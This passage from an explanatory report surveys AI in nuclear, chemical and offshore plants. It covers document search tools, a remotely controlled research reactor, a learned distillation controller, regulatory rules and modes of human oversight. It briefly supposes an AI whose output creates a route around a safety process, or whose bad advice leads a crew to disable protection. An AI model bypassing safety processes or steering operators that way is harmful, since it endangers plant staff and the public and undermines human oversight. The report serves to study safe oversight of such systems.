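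Such a rapid rise is evidence against the general claim that AI systems can act sensibly only in situations that their training covered, but it is much weaker evidence about how they would handle plant emergencies. In a game, the agent can see the complete and true state, take its time over each move and make mistakes without causing damage. A plant operator may have a false reading, ten minutes and one chance. Learning by trial and error helps an agent in the games, but it is the ability that would be most dangerous to use on real plant equipment. The agent could experiment on a digital twin instead, but it would learn how the twin behaves, and in a novel emergency the real plant may behave differently.

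## What plants use and what regulators allow

In the simulated trials, language-model agents could start pumps and change the targets of control loops. Most AI in working plants late in 2026 has no such access. It searches documents and drafts paperwork, and people decide what to do with the results. A few learned controllers adjust real equipment under supervision. Plants that largely run themselves are still only planned.

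### Searching and drafting in nuclear plants

By October 2026, suppliers had offered AI tools to almost all of the 94 American power reactors, and the operators of most had accepted. *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, takes these figures from a report in *IEEE Spectrum*. The tools mostly help with the huge amounts of paperwork that nuclear plants produce to prove that they comply with regulations and to record how they dealt with problems.

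One of them is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA. Its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), opened it to the North American nuclear fleet in August after a six-month pilot. Engineers can ask it a question in plain language and get an answer that cites the source records. They can also search reports of past events by meaning instead of by keyword. For example, an engineer with an overheating pump bearing might find a report from another plant that traced the same symptom to contaminated oil, then check whether their own pump has the same problem.

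If NIVA breaks down during an emergency, nobody has to take over from it, because the crew is already running the plant. The protection system is not involved.

AI also drafts documents for regulators. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a US government team used it to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. That day did not include a regulator's review, so the example shows how fast AI can draft an application but not how good the draft is. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Jackson Harter, who builds reactor models at Idaho National Laboratory, says that AI gets him 70 to 90 per cent of the way and that the expert who checks the work remains responsible for it.

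Errors in paperwork can still affect the plant. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) warns that AI used in design could leave hidden faults for operators to deal with. Suppose an AI tool with no access to the controls drafts an analysis that wrongly states that two pumps have separate power supplies, and the reviewers miss the mistake. Years later, one electrical fault stops both pumps, and the crew faces an emergency that its procedures assume cannot happen.

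### When a search tool becomes an adviser

Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for later in 2026. Its chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions for a very long time, because of the regulations and the risk.

Bye, who works on the Halden research programme in Norway, bases his own boundary on the *control loop*, which includes everything that directly influences the plant in real time, including human operators. A program that searches old event reports is outside the loop when an engineer uses it to plan next month's maintenance. It becomes part of the loop if an operator consults it while the water level is falling, even though it isn't wired to any valve, and Bye thinks the regulatory concerns then apply in full.

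With such an adviser, the crew stays in charge and the protection system can remain independent, but bad advice could lead the crew to switch that system off. The risk depends partly on the form of the advice. A list of possible causes, each with a reading that would confirm or exclude it, gives the crew something to check. A single confident diagnosis is quicker to use but easier to accept without thinking. Bye leaves open which a language model should provide.

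### A research reactor adjusted from another state

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced a test in which AI did affect a real reactor, PUR-1 at Purdue University in Indiana. Computers in Idaho calculated how to move one auxiliary control rod and sent the instructions through a cloud service in Virginia. The team first used a conventional automatic loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning. The system smoothed out small fluctuations and held the power steady without anyone on site moving a rod by hand.

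The reactor's own safety system could shut the reactor down at any time, whatever the remote program did, so this was supervised control with independent protection. The announcement describes steady operation and reports no test with a stuck rod, a false reading or a broken connection between the sites.

PUR-1 is also an unusually low-risk place to try this. According to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing*, it generates enough power to run about ten microwave ovens, or roughly 10 kilowatts. Just after a shutdown, it would still give off six or seven per cent of that, or 600 to 700 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. A large power reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would still give off around 200 megawatts. Dropping the rods practically ends the emergency at Purdue, but the crew of a large plant would still have to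 cool the core.

### A distillation column in routine use

The longest-running learned controller is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The control-system maker Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted its reinforcement-learning program after a field test of almost a year on a distillation column. The test began with 35 days (840 hours) of continuous control (Hydrocarbon Engineering, *Yokogawa’s AI Is adopted at ENEOS Materials chemical plant*). Yokogawa says the controller is still in routine use.

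When ENEOS chose the column, it was looking for a process that had good data and a clear aim, and on which operators still had to intervene often. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager there, explained in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* that the company did not want to replace conventional loops that already worked well. The controller therefore took over a job that fixed rules had not done adequately, which counts against the idea that automation cannot go beyond written rules. But operators had been doing the job every day, so neither the problem nor its solution was new.

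Years of good performance are also weak evidence of how a controller would handle rare events. If a column has a serious upset once a year on average, a 35-day test has about a 9 per cent chance of including one. For an emergency that occurs once in 20 years on average, four and a half years of operation have about a 20 per cent chance of including one. A supplier can truthfully report uninterrupted success even if its controller has never been tested by such an emergency. These reports also come from people who sell the product or chose to buy it.

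Chemical plants that follow the international standard IEC 61511 usually keep the shutdown system separate from ordinary process control. A plant with this separation can put a machine-learning controller in the ordinary control system. If a column behaves strangely, operators switch to manual control, and if they act too late, the shutdown system closes valves regardless of what the controller does.

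### Platforms without crews and a reactor still on paper

Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, plans to start production in 2027 at its Yggdrasil field, more than 150 kilometres off the coast. Operators will run the field from a control room in Stavanger. Two of its three platforms will normally have nobody on board, and the company hopes to leave the third empty at times. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the control systems, described the long-term aim in POWER Magazine as starting the whole field with one button. Most of the AI is not yet in place. Koch expects it to detect anomalies, recommend actions and plan work, while human operators keep the final authority.

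In an abnormal state, the people in Stavanger would take over. Norwegian offshore rules require the emergency shutdown system to work independently of other systems, so it should be able to make the platform safe without the Stavanger staff or the AI. The physical response changes most. Operators at Davis-Besse reached the stuck valves in minutes, whereas the nearest person able to free a valve on an empty platform may need a helicopter to get there. Keeping people off the platform protects them, but it also takes away one way to recover from a failure.

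China's ADANES project is further from operation. ADANES is a reactor design in which a particle accelerator supplies neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) mistakenly calls it an AI system. If the beam stops, the chain reaction stops, although the fuel still needs cooling. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a proposed AI addition to the design in July 2026. It has five layers: shared data, models of the plant's physics, control of the physical system, coordination among AI agents, and continuous improvement. China is developing a platform to verify the engineering, but the project offers no evidence of how AI performs in a working plant.

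404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy presented a future in which AI designs, builds and runs nuclear plants. One of his slides gave an estimate of under five per cent human intervention "during normal operations", which excludes emergencies. In a critique for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf warn that AI companies' investments in the nuclear firms that will power their data centres may create conflicts of interest. The chip-maker Nvidia, for instance, is one of Atomic Canyon's new investors.

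| System | Use of AI | Who acts in an abnormal state | Protection system |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIVA | Searches and summarises documents | The plant's crew, as before | Not involved |
| PUR-1 test | Moved one auxiliary control rod | Reactor staff | Independent, with the final say |
| Yokkaichi column | Controls the column | Plant operators | Separate under usual industry practice |
| Yggdrasil | Planned advice, later more autonomy | Operators in Stavanger | Independent under Norwegian rules |
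| AI for ADANES | Planned control and coordination | Not yet demonstrated | Not yet demonstrated |

### What nuclear regulators require

The NRC has no general ban on AI, but its older rules restrict what an AI system could do in a conventional power reactor. Its design criteria require the protection system to be separate enough from the control system that a single failure in the control system still leaves adequate protection. Only licensed operators may move the controls, and one must be present at them whenever the reactor is running.

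Section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations also lets a plant depart from its licence in an emergency, if this is needed immediately to protect the public and nobody can see an adequate way to do so within the licence. An AI system could suggest a departure, but the law requires a person, at minimum a licensed senior operator, to approve it. This supports part of premise 5, the claim that the people on duty will be able to use their judgement, although several of the simulator crews waited for a written criterion anyway.

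Matthew Dennis, who leads the NRC's preparations to regulate AI, said the agency is "very cautious" about adopting AI for its own work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Annual Conference session focuses on AI* (2026). An older report, Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, described systems that developers would keep out of all safety-related functions while the American, British and Canadian regulators worked on joint guidance. Those regulators published shared, non-binding considerations for developers in 2024.

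Britain's main test is more general. A plant must reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to handovers of control between AI and people. An operator would have to identify how a handover could fail, apply good practice to each type of failure, and add safety margins for any it had missed. If trials showed that an AI adviser made a plant safer at modest cost, the test might also require the owner to justify leaving it out.

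Bye thinks the emergency shutdown loop is not ready for AI, partly because the nuclear industry is still wary of ordinary digital equipment in that loop. He is more open to AI elsewhere if engineers *confine* it, which means limiting its inputs and outputs and putting conventional protection around it. His example is a learned controller for the level in a chemical tank. Engineers can test it over its whole intended range, and if it fails, a separate system prevents serious harm. The plant's safety case depends on that separate system, so nobody has to prove that the AI is always right.

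Without that arrangement, reliability would be very hard to prove. According to Bye, some AI developers are content with 94 per cent correct answers, but acceptable failure rates in nuclear control are around one in a million. To show a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about three million independent trials without a failure.

No human crew could meet that standard either. Risk analysts often estimate a chance of between one in a thousand and one in ten that a crew will fail at a necessary emergency action. Crews get their authority through training, examinations and legal responsibility, and other layers of protection allow for their mistakes. The absence of AI from emergency decisions therefore reflects how institutions judge evidence and who would be liable. No regulator has compared AI with people in emergencies, so its absence does not show that it performs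 worse.

Some of the caution also rests on assumptions that the evidence does not fully support. Mascherona and colleagues say that AI cannot adapt to unforeseen situations without reprogramming or retraining, but they take this claim from general literature and do not test it. The simulated agents that handled new combinations of faults are a partial counterexample.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is used as a *safety component* in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Safety components include parts whose failure could endanger people or property. A program that searches manuals would not normally count as one. Chemical production is not on the list, so a learned controller at a chemical works would be high-risk only by another route, for instance as a safety component of certain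 regulated equipment.

The Act requires documentation, robustness testing, monitoring after sale and incident reports for high-risk systems. DATUREX's *Human oversight* reproduces Article 14 and summarises it as a duty to design systems so that people can interpret the output, intervene, halt the system and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not forbid fully automated operation. Where relevant, it calls for built-in limits that the AI cannot override.

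These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In late 2026, a European grid operator therefore does not yet have to comply with Article 14.

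Stopping an AI system also does not necessarily make a plant safe. Article 14 mentions a stop button that brings the system to rest in a safe state. But if an operator stops a learned controller and the valves stay where they were, a column that has lost cooling keeps heating up. Shutting down a power grid is unsafe for its customers. Designers have to decide what takes over after the button is pressed, and that fallback might be wrong in an unforeseen event.

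Nobody has settled how to check compliance with human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may achieve little, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources. To be 95 per cent confident that operators catch at least nine in ten harmful AI actions, for instance, a plant would need 29 independent trials in a row without a miss. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), noted that the European standard on human oversight was still in development. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human does not by itself produce better outcomes and should not be used to deflect responsibility for what a system does.

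### Guidance on operational technology

On 3 December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from seven countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. *Operational technology* means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance with continuous testing, and build in oversight and safety. NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance* adds that incident response plans should also cover the AI. All of this is advice and creates no new legal obligations.

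Two risks in the guidance matter for novel emergencies. The first is *drift*, in which the plant slowly changes until a model no longer describes it. For example, deposits may build up in a heat exchanger until a valve setting that once gave enough cooling gives too little. Continuous testing can reveal this gradual distribution shift. The second risk is that AI may create a way to bypass a safety process. Testing the AI's accuracy would not detect that, so engineers have to trace every route by which its output can reach the equipment.

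### Handing over control

Two 2024 documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, both summarised by Sharma and Pursiainen, deal with these problems in more technical terms. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, covers AI in functions that affect safety. It also covers the use of conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, which is close to Bye's idea of confinement. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification, concerns whether people can control an automated AI system. It emphasises that people should be able to observe the system's state, that control should be able to pass between machine and person, that the system should react suitably to uncertainty, and that somebody should verify all this.

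Mascherona and colleagues describe several ways a handover can fail. The machine may not detect that a person should take over, or may alert them too late. The person may ignore the alert, take over without understanding the situation, or leave the handover half finished. The paper cites an event at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, when staff did not complete the transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual and power rose too far within about 40 seconds. That handover involved no AI, so better AI would not necessarily have prevented the event.

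Timing is the hardest requirement. Suppose a fault will shut a plant down in 20 minutes, and a learned controller compensates for 12 minutes before it detects that it is failing. The operator then needs five minutes to understand the problem and two to act, which leaves one minute to spare. If the controller compensates slightly better and does not detect the failure until 14 minutes have passed, the operator will be too late. The timing of the alert should therefore depend on how long a person will need, as well as on how well the controller is compensating. Experiments on taking over from automation give reason to make that estimate generous.

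### Four modes of human oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen propose choosing one of four arrangements based on the task, the time available and the consequences of an error. The last column of the table follows from their definitions.

| Mode | Role of people | Suggested use | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | None in routine operation | Balancing a grid within milliseconds | The AI acts within preset limits |
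| On the loop | Supervise, and override if necessary | Steady operation, predicting maintenance | The AI carries on |
| In the loop | Approve important actions beforehand | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network | The action waits |
| In command | Set goals, limits and points for escalation | Crises and unexpected events | The AI keeps to its existing limits |

Whether a supervisor is on the loop or in the loop matters most when people are overloaded. If the supervisor misses a message, an on-the-loop system may take a harmful action, while an in-the-loop system may fail to take a necessary one. Requiring approval is therefore safer only when waiting is safer than acting, so it suits reconnecting a damaged line but not starting emergency cooling.

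Sharma and Pursiainen expect plants to switch between modes or use several at once, and they assign unexpected events to people in command. This fits section 50.54(x), which also has a person decide whether to depart from the rules. But somebody, or some program, first has to recognise that the event is unexpected. At Three Mile Island the operators would have had no reason to change modes, because they thought they were dealing with a familiar problem.
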